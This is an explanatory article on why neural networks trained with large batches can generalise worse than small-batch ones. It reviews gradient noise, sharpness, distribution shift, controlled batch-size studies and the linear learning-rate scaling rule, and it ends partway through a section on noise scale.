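# The large-batch generalization gap, and whether small-batch training generalises better under distribution shift

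## Batch size, gradient noise and the two meanings of generalization gap

The large-batch generalization gap is the test accuracy that a neural network loses when it trains on large batches of examples instead of small ones. The gap is puzzling because it can appear even when both networks fit the training data equally well. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in the gap by reporting drops of up to about five percentage points. The gap matters in practice because large batches let many processors share the work of training, which saves time. Researchers have since disagreed about how general the gap is and what causes it. Another question is whether small batches also help when the test data come from a different source than the training data.

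### Steps, batches and epochs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For each training example, a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct answer, and training changes the weights to reduce the average loss over the training set. In classification, the loss is usually a smooth substitute for the error rate. A tiny change in one weight rarely changes whether an answer is correct, so the error rate would give training no slope to follow.

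The gradient is the list of those slopes, one for each weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Full-batch gradient descent computes the gradient over all N training examples and then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with an estimate, which it computes from a random batch of B examples:

new weights = old weights − η × (average gradient of the B examples)

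Here η is the learning rate. Each update is called a step, and one pass through the training set is an epoch. When B equals N, SGD becomes full-batch gradient descent.

*Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Masters and Luschi, 2018) points out that "batch" training originally meant training on the entire data set, and that what people now call a batch is strictly a "mini-batch". Some early work also summed the gradients in a batch, whereas current software averages them, so a learning rate from that work has to be multiplied by the batch size B to compare it with a modern one.

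The CIFAR-10 dataset, which many batch-size experiments use, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. An epoch takes 1,563 steps at batch size 32, the last on a half-filled batch, and 10 steps at batch size 5,000. Both runs compute 50,000 example gradients per epoch, but the small-batch run updates its weights about 156 times as often.

### Why a small batch gives a noisy gradient

The gradient of a random batch is an unbiased estimate of the full-batch gradient, meaning that it equals the full-batch gradient on average. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) derives this from the fact that each of the N training examples has the same chance, B/N, of landing in a batch of size B. The expected sum of the batch's gradients is therefore B/N times the sum over all examples. Dividing by B gives the mean over all examples, which is the full-batch gradient.

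Any single batch will still miss. Gradient noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the gradient over the whole training set, and Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give its exact covariance for a batch that contains no example twice:

Cov(batch gradient) = (1/B) × (1 − B/N) × S

Here S is the covariance matrix of the individual examples' gradients. It records how widely the gradients vary for each weight and how they vary together for each pair of weights. The factor 1/B comes from averaging over the B examples in the batch. The factor in brackets corrects for the finite training set, making the noise zero when the batch contains every example.

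The formula holds in a small example. Suppose four examples have gradients of 1, 3, 5 and 7 for a single weight. The full gradient is 4 and S is 20/3. The six possible batches of two have averages 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6. The mean of these averages is 4, matching the full gradient, and their variance is 10/6, which equals ½ × ½ × 20/3.

For batches much smaller than the training set, the bracket is close to 1 and the variance falls roughly as 1/B. The 1/B rule is exact when every batch consists of fresh data. Under this rule, going from batch size 32 to 8,192 reduces the variance 256-fold and the standard deviation 16-fold. (With a training set of 50,000 examples, the bracket raises the reduction in standard deviation to about 17.5-fold.) Halving the standard deviation takes close to four times as many examples per step, unless the batch is a sizeable part of the training set.

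At fixed weights, batch size changes the strength of the noise but not its pattern across the weights, because S determines that pattern. How far the noise moves the weights also depends on the learning rate, so researchers often track the ratio of learning rate to batch size, called the temperature.

An experiment that varies only the batch size B changes how stale the gradients are as well as how noisy they are. One step at batch size 8,192 uses as many examples as 256 steps at batch size 32, but the small-batch run recomputes its gradient at new weights after every 32 examples, while the large-batch run computes all 8,192 gradients at the old weights. Masters and Luschi describe large-batch training as accepting stale gradients in exchange for parallelism.

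### Two gaps with one name

Keskar and colleagues used "generalization gap" for the drop in accuracy between a small-batch and a large-batch run on the same test data. Elsewhere in machine learning, the phrase usually means the difference between one model's performance on training data and on unseen data. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) uses it that way, and so do Johnson and Zhang (2023) in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*. We call the first quantity the large-batch gap and the second the train-test gap.

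Invented numbers show how one can change without the other.

| Situation | Batch | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Train-test gap | Large-batch gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large batch fits worse | small | 99% | 93% | 6 | |
| | large | 96% | 90% | 6 | 3 |
| Large batch fits better | small | 97% | 92% | 5 | |
| | large | 100% | 92% | 8 | 0 |
| Both fit equally | small | 100% | 94% | 6 | |
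| | large | 100% | 91% | 9 | 3 |

In the table, the large-batch gap always equals the drop in training accuracy from the small-batch run to the large-batch run, plus the increase in the train-test gap. If the large-batch run only fits the training data worse, the problem is optimization, and more steps or a better learning rate may fix it. If both runs fit the training data equally well, the whole large-batch gap must come from a difference in how well the two solutions generalize to new data. Most theories about noise and flatness are attempts to explain this second case.

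Two networks can both classify every training image correctly and still not fit the training data equally well, because one may be much more confident in its predictions. *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that small-batch runs generally ended with lower training loss than large-batch runs, and argues that comparing final training accuracies can therefore mislead.

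### Equal epochs, equal steps or unlimited compute

Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) write in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* that all the published comparisons they knew of decided how long each run should last in one of three ways.

With an equal-epoch budget, every run processes the same number of examples and so uses the same amount of computation, but a large-batch run takes far fewer steps. Over 200 epochs of CIFAR-10, training takes 312,600 steps at batch size 32 and 1,400 at batch size 8,192.

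With an equal-step budget, every run updates its weights the same number of times. Matching those 312,600 steps at batch size 8,192 would take roughly 45,000 epochs and more than 200 times the computation. But if enough processors work in parallel, the time per step barely depends on the batch size, so a user who is short of time rather than hardware may care about the number of steps.

With unlimited compute, each run continues until it stops improving, which seems like the fairest test but is hard to carry out. Shallue and colleagues found that even on MNIST, a small, easy dataset of handwritten digits, performance levelled off only after millions of steps with small batches or thousands of epochs with large ones. The stopping rule also matters, because test accuracy can start to fall while training loss is still decreasing.

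The choice of training budget can reverse the effect of batch size on test accuracy. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a Wide-ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and searched for the best learning rate at every batch size. With plain SGD and 200 epochs for every run, test accuracy was level up to a batch size of about 512 and fell beyond it. Training loss also got worse, so the drop in accuracy could have come from poor fitting, poor generalization or both. They then gave every run 9,765 steps, using SGD with momentum, a variant that carries over part of the previous updates. Test accuracy rose from 93.5% at batch size 256 to 94.9% at 2,048, then fell to 92.5% at 16,384. Training loss at 16,384 was about a third of its value at 2,048, so poor fitting cannot explain the fall.

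Batches above 512 appear to hurt when runs are compared at equal epochs. At equal steps, the turning point is somewhere above 2,048, and a drop remains beyond it despite the extra steps.

The learning rate raises a similar problem. Some studies tune it at one batch size and use a fixed rule to set it for the others, which Shallue and colleagues note can favour batch sizes near the tuned one. Batch normalization, a common technique, rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and spread across the batch, so changing the batch size also changes the function being trained. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by computing those statistics over groups of 64 examples at every batch size.

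### Sharpness in one dimension

Many explanations of the large-batch gap refer to the shape of the loss around the final weights. For a network with one weight, the training loss plotted against that weight is a curve with valleys, and training ends near the bottom of one. Close to the bottom, the loss rises by about ½ × c × d², where d is the distance from the lowest point and c is the curvature, the second derivative of the loss. If two valleys are equally deep but one has c = 1 and the other has c = 100, moving the weight 0.1 from the lowest point raises the loss by about 0.005 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

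If the test loss has the same shape but is shifted 0.1 to the right, weights at the minimum of the training loss are slightly off the minimum of the test loss. This displacement raises the test loss a hundred times more in the narrow valley than in the wide one. Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) base their theory on this picture in *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*.

With many weights, the second derivative becomes a square table of numbers called the Hessian. Each entry is how fast the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. The eigenvalues of the Hessian are the curvatures along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue, and flatness means low sharpness. With two weights and eigenvalues of 100 and 1, the valley is a long trench, steep across and gentle along its length. Real networks can have a similar shape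 in far more dimensions, so a sharp minimum need not be steep in every direction.

### Four ways for test data to differ

A random split of 60,000 images into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing draws both sets from the same distribution, but the sets contain different images, so their losses have slightly different minima. This difference is called sampling shift, and it shrinks as the sets grow. Distribution shift is a difference between the distributions themselves, and more data from the training distribution does not remove it. Accuracy under distribution shift is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

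Perturbed inputs are the simplest kind of distribution shift: the same sort of images with blur, noise or altered brightness.

Changes in how subgroups and labels combine are harder to see. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with the task of naming coloured shapes. If all training squares are red, all ellipses yellow and all hearts blue, colour predicts shape perfectly in training but not at all in test data that mix the colours freely, so the correlation is spurious. In a milder version, red objects are rare in training and common in the test set, so only the proportions change. Real data often combine the two. The CelebA collection of face photographs contains very few blond men, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes that models therefore tend to use gender to predict hair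 colour.

A new domain contains values absent from training, such as a new colour. In the medical data set Camelyon17, the training slides come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth, where staining and sample collection may differ.

The borders between these kinds of shift are partly a matter of convention. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) treats unseen values as an extreme case of uneven proportions, and *Change is Hard* (2023) classes them as subpopulation shift. The border with sampling shift is not always clear either. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large image collection, by repeating the original collection procedure, accuracy dropped. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) later estimated that the link between features and labels had changed non-trivially between the two versions.

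An explanation of one kind of shift may not carry over to the others. In the framework of Wiles and colleagues, uneven proportions and new domains change how often an attribute such as colour takes each value, while a spurious correlation changes what the attribute implies about the label. A network could therefore handle unfamiliar colours well and still make errors when the link between colour and label in the training data no longer holds at test time.

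Evidence is mixed on whether a training method's gains under one distribution shift carry over to others. Ye and colleagues tested specialised algorithms on two groups of data sets, one dominated by new features and the other by changed correlations, and most beat standard training on at most one group. Jeon and colleagues, with over 100,000 models, found instead that a method that helps under one shift tends to help under others. For perturbed inputs, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between accuracy on artificially corrupted street scenes and accuracy on real scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. An earlier study that Jeon and colleagues cite found that robustness to synthetic shifts does not guarantee robustness to natural ones. These studies compare training methods, not batch sizes, so they can only suggest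 what to expect from a smaller B.

The flatness argument has a more specific problem, because it needs the test minimum to be close to the training minimum. Bradley and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and note that large enough data sets can satisfy it when there is no distribution shift. It is not guaranteed to hold for images from a new hospital with different staining. A network at a wide, flat minimum may also have learned to use colour and ignore shape.

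## What controlled comparisons of batch sizes show

On test data from the same distribution as the training data, some experiments show a large-batch gap and others show none. Much of the disagreement comes from whether the experimenters fixed the learning rate, the number of epochs or the number of steps while they changed the batch size. In several experiments, however, large batches did worse even with a tuned learning rate and as many steps as small batches.

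### Equal fit, unequal test accuracy

Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks both with batches of 256 examples and with batches of a tenth of the training set. The larger batches held 6,000 images for MNIST, 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT, a speech data set. Two networks were fully connected, and the other four were convolutional networks, a standard design for images, based on AlexNet and VGG. Every run used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight, and continued until the loss stopped improving. The accuracies below are averages over five random starting points.

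| Network and data | Training accuracy, small batch | Training accuracy, large batch | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Large-batch gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66% | 99.92% | 98.03% | 97.81% | 0.2 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 99.99% | 98.35% | 64.02% | 59.45% | 4.6 |
| AlexNet-style, CIFAR-10 | 99.89% | 99.66% | 80.04% | 77.26% | 2.8 |
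| VGG-style, CIFAR-10 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 89.24% | 87.26% | 2.0 |
| AlexNet-style, CIFAR-100 | 99.56% | 99.88% | 49.58% | 46.45% | 3.1 |
| VGG-style, CIFAR-100 | 99.10% | 99.57% | 63.08% | 57.81% | 5.3 |

The small batch did better on the test data in all six cases. On TIMIT, the large batch also had 1.6 points lower training accuracy, which accounts for about a third of the test gap. The largest test gap was 5.3 points, for the VGG-style network on CIFAR-100. Poor fitting cannot explain that gap, because the large batch gave slightly higher training accuracy.

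Overtraining is another possible cause of the gap. A network trained for too long starts to learn peculiarities of its training examples, so its test accuracy peaks and then declines. Stopping at the peak avoids the decline. Keskar and colleagues saw no such pattern in their test curves and concluded that early stopping would not close the gap.

In an experiment that trained networks for 100 epochs at a range of batch sizes, test accuracy dropped sharply above a batch size of about 500 for the AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10, and above about 15,000 for the network on TIMIT. The batch size at which large batches start to hurt therefore depends heavily on the task.

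Keskar and colleagues also combined the two methods. They trained a network for 100 epochs with batches of 256, saved its weights after every epoch, and started a 100-epoch large-batch run from each set of saved weights. Starting from the first few epochs brought no improvement, but later starts led to better test accuracy and less sharp solutions. Large batches can apparently finish training well once small batches have brought the weights to a good region. But the runs that started later also began with a fairly accurate network, so the experiment suggests that large batches do their harm early in training without establishing why.

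### Equal epochs favour very small batches

Keskar and colleagues compared batches of hundreds with batches of thousands. Masters and Luschi tested batch sizes from 2 to 2,048. They trained AlexNet-style networks and ResNets, a family of deep image classifiers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used SGD without momentum to isolate the interaction between batch size and learning rate. At every batch size they tried ratios of learning rate to batch size from 1/4,096 to 1, so no batch size was tested only at a learning rate suited to another.

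Without batch normalization, the best test accuracy on CIFAR-10 came at batch sizes of 8 or below for the AlexNet-style network and at 2 and 4 for two of the ResNets. The deepest network, ResNet-32, failed to train at batch sizes from 16 to 2,048. With batch normalization, ResNet-32 trained at larger sizes too, but 4 and 8 were still the best. Masters and Luschi conclude that batch sizes of 32 or below gave the best results in every case, although their best ImageNet accuracies came at sizes between 16 and 64. The ImageNet result at 64 depended heavily on the learning rate.

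They also tested whether batch normalization was responsible by computing its statistics over small groups of examples while keeping a large batch for the weight update. Small groups often helped, but accuracy still fell as the batch for the weight update grew. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, helped large batches, but they still performed worse than the smallest ones.

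All these comparisons trained each batch size for the same number of epochs, which was 82 for most of the CIFAR-10 runs. That is about a million steps at batch size 4 and about 2,000 at batch size 2,048. The experiments show which batch size gives the best accuracy for a fixed amount of computation, but they cannot separate the effect of gradient noise from the effect of 500 times as many updates.

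Recent equal-epoch experiments show the same pattern and have the same limitation. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 80 epochs, with five random seeds per batch size. Test accuracy fell from 85.5% at batch size 32 to 83.3% at 2,048, although every run reached 100% training accuracy. Johannsen used a rule to raise the learning rate with the batch size and did not tune it separately for each size. The learning rate rose 20-fold while the batch size rose 64-fold, so the temperature also fell about threefold. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also reports lower test accuracy at larger batch sizes, in an experiment with 50 random initialisations on a fixed data set.

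*Tula* (2026), a paper on distributed training, reports much larger drops. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 82% at batch size 128 to 37% at 2,048, and that of MobileNetv3, a compact image classifier, fell from 80% at 256 to 20% at 8,192. These drops are many times larger than those in experiments that tuned the learning rate at every batch size, so they are weak evidence about the effect of noise itself.

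### The case that tuning and training length explain the gap

Shallue and colleagues argued that poor tuning and unequal numbers of steps could explain most of the earlier findings. Keskar and colleagues had used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, so on CIFAR-10 the ratio of learning rate to batch size was almost 20 times lower for the large batch. They had also presumably computed batch normalization statistics over the whole batch, which makes the function being trained depend on batch size. When they augmented the training images with rotations, shifts and mirror images, final large-batch test accuracy ranged from 1.5 points below to 2.8 points above small-batch accuracy.

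To measure the effect of batch size without these problems, Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models across 35 workloads, each a combination of network, data set and training algorithm. The models included image classifiers and language models. For each workload, they chose a target error on held-out data and counted the training steps needed to reach it. They tuned the learning rate, its decay schedule if there was one, and the momentum separately at each batch size, usually by trying 100 random settings.

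Every workload went through the same three stages as the batch grew:

1. Doubling the batch size halved the number of steps, so the total number of examples stayed the same. Shallue and colleagues call this perfect scaling.
2. Doubling the batch size still saved steps, but fewer than half.
3. Larger batches saved no steps at all.

The first stage, perfect scaling, ended at batch sizes between 16 and 8,192, and the third began between about 512 and 65,536. The critical batch size is the size beyond which further increases save few steps and waste data. An equal-epoch comparison halves the number of steps whenever the batch size doubles, but half the steps are enough to reach the same error only during perfect scaling. After that stage, the large-batch run stops before it reaches that error, whether or not noise helps generalization.

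The choice of optimizer partly explains Masters and Luschi's finding that the accuracy of a ResNet-8 without batch normalization fell beyond a batch size of 16. Shallue and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that perfect scaling ended at exactly 16 with plain SGD but lasted until 256 with Nesterov momentum.

The best learning rate usually rose with batch size, but for some workloads it fell. It did not consistently follow either of the simple rules, which scale the rate in proportion to the batch size or to its square root.

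Tuning can also be harder for large batches. Shallue and colleagues found that the range of settings that gave fast training of a language model shrank as the batch grew when epochs were limited, but widened when steps were limited. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that small batches are also less sensitive to Adam's settings. A batch size of one gave nearly the best loss at every learning rate in the search, while the loss at larger batch sizes rose sharply away from the best setting. The same amount of tuning can therefore leave a large-batch run further from its own optimum.

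More steps also help large batches in recent work. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) examines LoRA, a method that adapts a language model by training a small set of added weights. With the number of examples fixed, larger batches did worse, which the paper attributes partly to too few steps. When every run instead took 200 steps on a set of mathematics problems, larger batches did better, with diminishing returns beyond a certain size.

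Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that a larger batch necessarily makes a model worse. A larger batch never needed more steps to reach the target in any of their workloads. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, they trained for up to 25 hours per setting, and the remaining differences between batch sizes were too small to distinguish from noise.

Shallue and colleagues mainly measured how many training steps each batch size needed to reach a target error, which does not show whether a smaller batch would have gone on to reach a lower error. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 could not reach the 25% target within the training budget at batch sizes above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in each label. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no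 visible effect at small ones. It also reduced overfitting at large batch sizes, which is consistent with small batches providing some regularization (a restraint on overfitting) themselves.

### Large batches that fit better and test worse

Smith and colleagues tested whether gradient noise helps when poor tuning and a lack of steps are ruled out as explanations. For their main image classifier, they trained 15 networks at every combination of batch size and learning rate and kept the best 12. For each batch size, they then chose the learning rate with the highest average test accuracy. The learning rate stayed constant for the first half of training and then halved at regular intervals. Because they chose the rate on the test set, the accuracies are slightly optimistic, but they used the same procedure at all batch sizes.

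The argument starts from a limit on the learning rate η. Near a minimum with curvature c, the slope at distance d is c × d, so a step of gradient descent changes the distance from d to (1 − ηc) × d. If η is above 2/c, each step overshoots the minimum and ends further from it than it started. With c = 100, the limit is 0.02. In a network with many weights, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian takes the place of c.

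With small batches, the best learning rate is usually well below this limit because of noise. In this noise-dominated regime, as Smith and colleagues call it, the best learning rate rises in proportion to the batch size, so the temperature and the final accuracy barely change. Eventually the learning rate approaches the limit and can rise no further. In this curvature-dominated regime, a larger batch lowers the temperature, and tuning the learning rate cannot prevent this.

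The equal-epoch results fitted this account. For a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for plain SGD rose in proportion to the batch size up to about 512, then stayed constant. Test accuracy fell beyond the same batch size. Momentum made no difference below 512 and helped above it. Well-tuned runs at two batch sizes in the noise-dominated regime, such as 64 and 256, have about the same temperature, so comparing them gives little evidence about the value of noise, and a real test needs much larger batches.

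On ImageNet, the batch sizes tried may have been too small to show a generalization gap. A ResNet-50 trained with momentum for 90 epochs reached 77.0% accuracy at batch size 256 and 76.8% at 4,096, and its best learning rate was still rising in proportion to the batch size. These figures come from one training run per setting.

The equal-step experiments covered several networks. Each row below compares the batch size that gave the best test result with a larger one. For the language model, the measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each point. Lower perplexity is better.

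| Network and data | Steps | Best batch size and test result | Larger batch size and test result | Training loss, best → larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 9,765 | 2,048: 94.9% | 32,768: 89.9% | 0.058 → 0.039 |
| Same, without batch normalization | 156,250 | 128: 94.6% | 2,048: 93.0% | 0.122 → 0.054 |
| Larger Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 9,765 | 2,048: 80.2% | 8,192: 78.1% | 0.132 → 0.045 |
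| Same, without batch normalization | 156,250 | 128: 79.4% | 1,024: 76.0% | 0.0011 → 0.0009 |
| LSTM language model, Penn Treebank | 16,560 | 64: perplexity 81.7 | 256: perplexity 92.2 | perplexity 23.3 → 15.7 |

In every row the larger batch reached a lower training loss but a worse test result, so neither too few steps nor poor fitting can explain the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained the Wide-ResNet for fewer steps at batch size 16,384, in case the large-batch runs had trained for too long, but its test accuracy did not improve. The gap also appeared without batch normalization and at much smaller batch sizes. It was very weak in one other model, an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs images of digits. Its test error rose only from 2.91 at batch size 64 to 2.98 at 4,096.

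They then asked whether noise still helps when training runs longer. Holding the batch size at 64, they trained the Wide-ResNet for between 50 and 6,400 epochs. The learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell 16-fold over that range, as one would expect if longer runs can use smaller, more precise steps, while the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy only halved. Even with plenty of compute, a high temperature early in training gave better test accuracy. The autoencoder was again an exception, as its best learning rate for test error fell with longer training.

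These results are compatible with those of Shallue and colleagues. Large batches did worse under one realistic recipe, with tuned learning rates, weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and augmented images, but they might do as well under a different recipe. *Train longer, generalize better* reports matching small-batch accuracy after several changes to large-batch training, and *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) argues that good generalization does not require the noise that small batches add. Researchers still disagree about whether small batches offer anything that other forms of regularization cannot replace.

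### The same pattern in language models on repeated text

The closest recent replication comes from language models. Developers usually train these on each piece of text about once, but good text is limited. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) studied the effect of training a model on the same billion tokens (words or parts of words) many times. Min trained models of 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion weights with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of epochs at each batch size, so each run could continue for as long as it kept improving on held-out text.

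A batch size of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens was the best of those tried for all three models. For the largest model, held-out loss was 2.977 at batch size 64 and 3.124 at 512 (perplexities of about 19.6 and 22.7). The differences in loss for the two smaller models were 0.043 and 0.084.

Early in training, the 1.5-billion-weight model at batch size 512 lagged behind the one at 64 because it had taken fewer steps. Its training loss later dropped below that of the batch-size-64 run, but its held-out loss stayed higher and eventually rose. That loss was lowest after 8 epochs, compared with 20 for batch size 64. More training would have made the large-batch model worse, so a lack of steps does not explain this gap either. Unlike Keskar and colleagues, Min saw overfitting from training too long, and it began earlier with the large batch.

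Batches could also be too small. At batch size 16, the largest model eventually reached a lower training loss than at 64 but a higher held-out loss. Min attributes this to the extra steps, which kept improving the fit to the repeated text after they had stopped helping on new text. At the same learning rate, gradient noise is stronger at 16 than at 64, so this result does not fit a simple rule that more noise improves generalization.

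Other forms of regularization again provided part of the benefit of a small batch. Min rearranged the documents into new sequences in every epoch, used the same table of word representations for input and output, and applied weight decay to that table. Results improved at both batch sizes, and the difference between 64 and 512 for the largest model shrank from 0.147 to 0.084. For the two smaller models, the best batch size rose to 128.

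### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What was held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keskar and colleagues | Adam and its learning rate; training until the loss stopped improving | Batches of a tenth of the data lost 0.2 to 5.3 points of test accuracy against batches of 256 |
| Masters and Luschi | Epochs; plain SGD, with a search over learning rates at each batch size | Best accuracy mostly at 32 or below; 16 to 64 on ImageNet |
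| Shallue and colleagues | Target error; separate tuning at each batch size | Larger batches never needed more steps; ImageNet needed label smoothing above 16,384 |
| Smith and colleagues, equal epochs | 200 epochs on CIFAR-10; learning rate tuned at each batch size | With plain SGD, accuracy level up to about 512, then lower |
| Smith and colleagues, equal steps | 9,765 steps on CIFAR-10; learning rate tuned at each batch size | Accuracy rose up to 2,048, then fell by 5 points at 32,768 despite lower training loss |
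| Johannsen | 80 epochs on CIFAR-10; learning rate set by a rule | 85.5% at 32, 83.3% at 2,048 |
| *Beware of the Batch Size* | 200 steps of LoRA fine-tuning | Larger batches better, up to a point |
| Min | A billion tokens of text; learning rate, weight decay and epochs tuned at each batch size | Held-out loss lowest at 64 sequences, higher at both 16 and 512 for the largest model |

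## How batch size and learning rate set the noise in training

Smith and colleagues found that a well-tuned learning rate can hide the effect of batch size over a wide range, because runs at the same temperature behave almost alike. This rule is an approximation that treats SGD as a continuous random process. It fails when the steps become too large, and it omits one effect of noise on the average path of training.

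### Adding up the noise

One step of SGD is a step of full-batch gradient descent with an error added:

new weights = old weights − η × (full gradient) − η × (gradient noise)

Take a single weight, and let s be the variance of its gradient across individual examples. The noise in a batch of B examples has a variance of about s/B, so each step shifts the weight by a random amount with variance η² × s/B. A higher learning rate also means that training needs fewer steps to cover the same ground. To compare runs fairly, measure training time as the learning rate times the number of steps. One unit of time then takes 1/η steps, and if the errors are independent, their variances add:

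(1/η) × η² × s/B = (η/B) × s

The full gradient moves the weight by the same amount per unit of time at any small learning rate, so runs differ only in the ratio η/B, the temperature.

Shrinking the steps until the path becomes continuous gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation for a quantity that drifts and jitters at the same time:

change in weights = −(full gradient) × dt + √(η/B) × S^½ × dW

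Here dt is a very short time and dW is random noise with variance dt in every direction. The matrix S^½, the square root of the gradient covariance S, stretches that noise into the same pattern as SGD noise. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues derive the equation in this form in *Width of Minima Reached by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018), and point out that simulating it in time steps of length η gives the SGD update with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise.

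The word "temperature" comes from physics, where heat keeps particles moving around the lowest point of a valley. SGD at a constant learning rate behaves similarly. In a valley with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by (1 − ηc) and adds noise. The variance V of the weight around the minimum stops changing when

V = (1 − ηc)² × V + η² × s/B, which gives V = (η/B) × s / (c × (2 − ηc))

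When ηc is small, the last bracket is close to 2 and V is proportional to the temperature. The analogy is looser in a real network. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that η/B acts as a physical temperature only in special cases, such as when the noise is roughly equally strong in all directions.

### The linear scaling rule

If temperature is what matters, the learning rate should scale in proportion to the batch size, which is known as the linear scaling rule. A learning rate of 0.1 at batch size 128 and one of 0.8 at batch size 1,024 both give a temperature of about 0.00078.

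The rule also follows from arithmetic. Eight steps at batch size 128 and learning rate 0.1 use 1,024 examples. Together they move the weights by 0.1 times the sum of the eight batch gradients, or 0.8 times their average. If the gradients do not change much over those eight steps, one step at batch size 1,024 and learning rate 0.8 makes nearly the same movement, and the rule works.

An older alternative, which *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Alex Krizhevsky, scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. In the example, the learning rate would rise to only about 0.28. This keeps the variance of each step's noise constant, but the large-batch run takes an eighth as many steps per epoch, so it accumulates an eighth of the noise variance per epoch.

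Jastrzębski and colleagues compared the linear and square-root rules on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-56 at batch size 50 with a starting learning rate of 0.1, then at batch size 500 with learning rates from 0.2 to 1.2. The training curve at 1.0, the value given by the linear rule, was closest to the small-batch curve. The value given by the square-root rule, 0.316, produced a worse match. A VGG-11 network showed the same pattern when they raised the batch size from 50 to 250.

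They also trained VGG-11 twice, raising and lowering the temperature over the same range in different ways. In one run, they varied the learning rate between 0.001 and 0.005 at batch size 128. In the other, they held the learning rate at 0.005 and varied the batch size between 128 and 640. The two runs had similar accuracy curves. In an experiment on Fashion-MNIST, with 200 epochs per run, validation accuracy rose with the temperature and was about the same for different batch sizes at the same temperature.

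The match had a limit. Jastrzębski and colleagues started from a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 50, multiplied both by the same factor, and trained for 200 epochs. All the runs below therefore have the same temperature, and the accuracies are averages over five random seeds.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Validation accuracy, 45,000 training examples | Validation accuracy, 12,000 training examples |
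|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 90.4% | 83.0% |
| 0.5 | 250 | 90.3% | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 450 | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| 1.1 | 550 | 89.7% | 81.0% |
| 1.3 | 650 | 89.1% | 69.3% |
| 1.5 | 750 | 88.6% (at least one run diverged) | 77.5% (at least one run diverged) |

With 45,000 examples, a ninefold increase caused a drop of only 0.4 points. With the smaller data set, the drop was 1.6 points over the same range, and training became unstable beyond that range.

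The formula for the valley shows one reason for the limit. At curvature 1, the bracket (2 − ηc) is 1.9 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 1.2 for a learning rate of 0.8, so the variance V is 58% larger at the higher rate even though the temperature is the same. At curvature 2.5, the run with learning rate 0.1 settles, but the run with 0.8 never does. In directions with low curvature, raising the learning rate at the same temperature barely changes V.

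The rule is also specific to SGD. SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves each weight by a fixed amount. When noise dominates, the sign is often wrong, and a larger batch makes it right more often. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) shows that the average movement per step then grows with the square root of the batch size, which favours square-root scaling. Once the sign is almost always right, a larger batch no longer increases the movement, and the learning rate must rise in proportion to the batch size to make up for taking fewer steps. Temperature is therefore a poor guide to experiments that use Adam, including those of Keskar and colleagues.

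### An optimum amount of noise

Neither the highest nor the lowest temperature gives the best test accuracy. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the strength of the noise with a closely related quantity, the noise scale:

g = η × (N/B − 1) ≈ η × N/B

The training set size N appears in g because Smith and Le sum the loss over the training set instead of averaging it. The exact version of g is N times the temperature times (1 − B/N), where the factor (1 − B/N) is the same correction for a finite training set as in the covariance of gradient noise. For 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, g is about 39.

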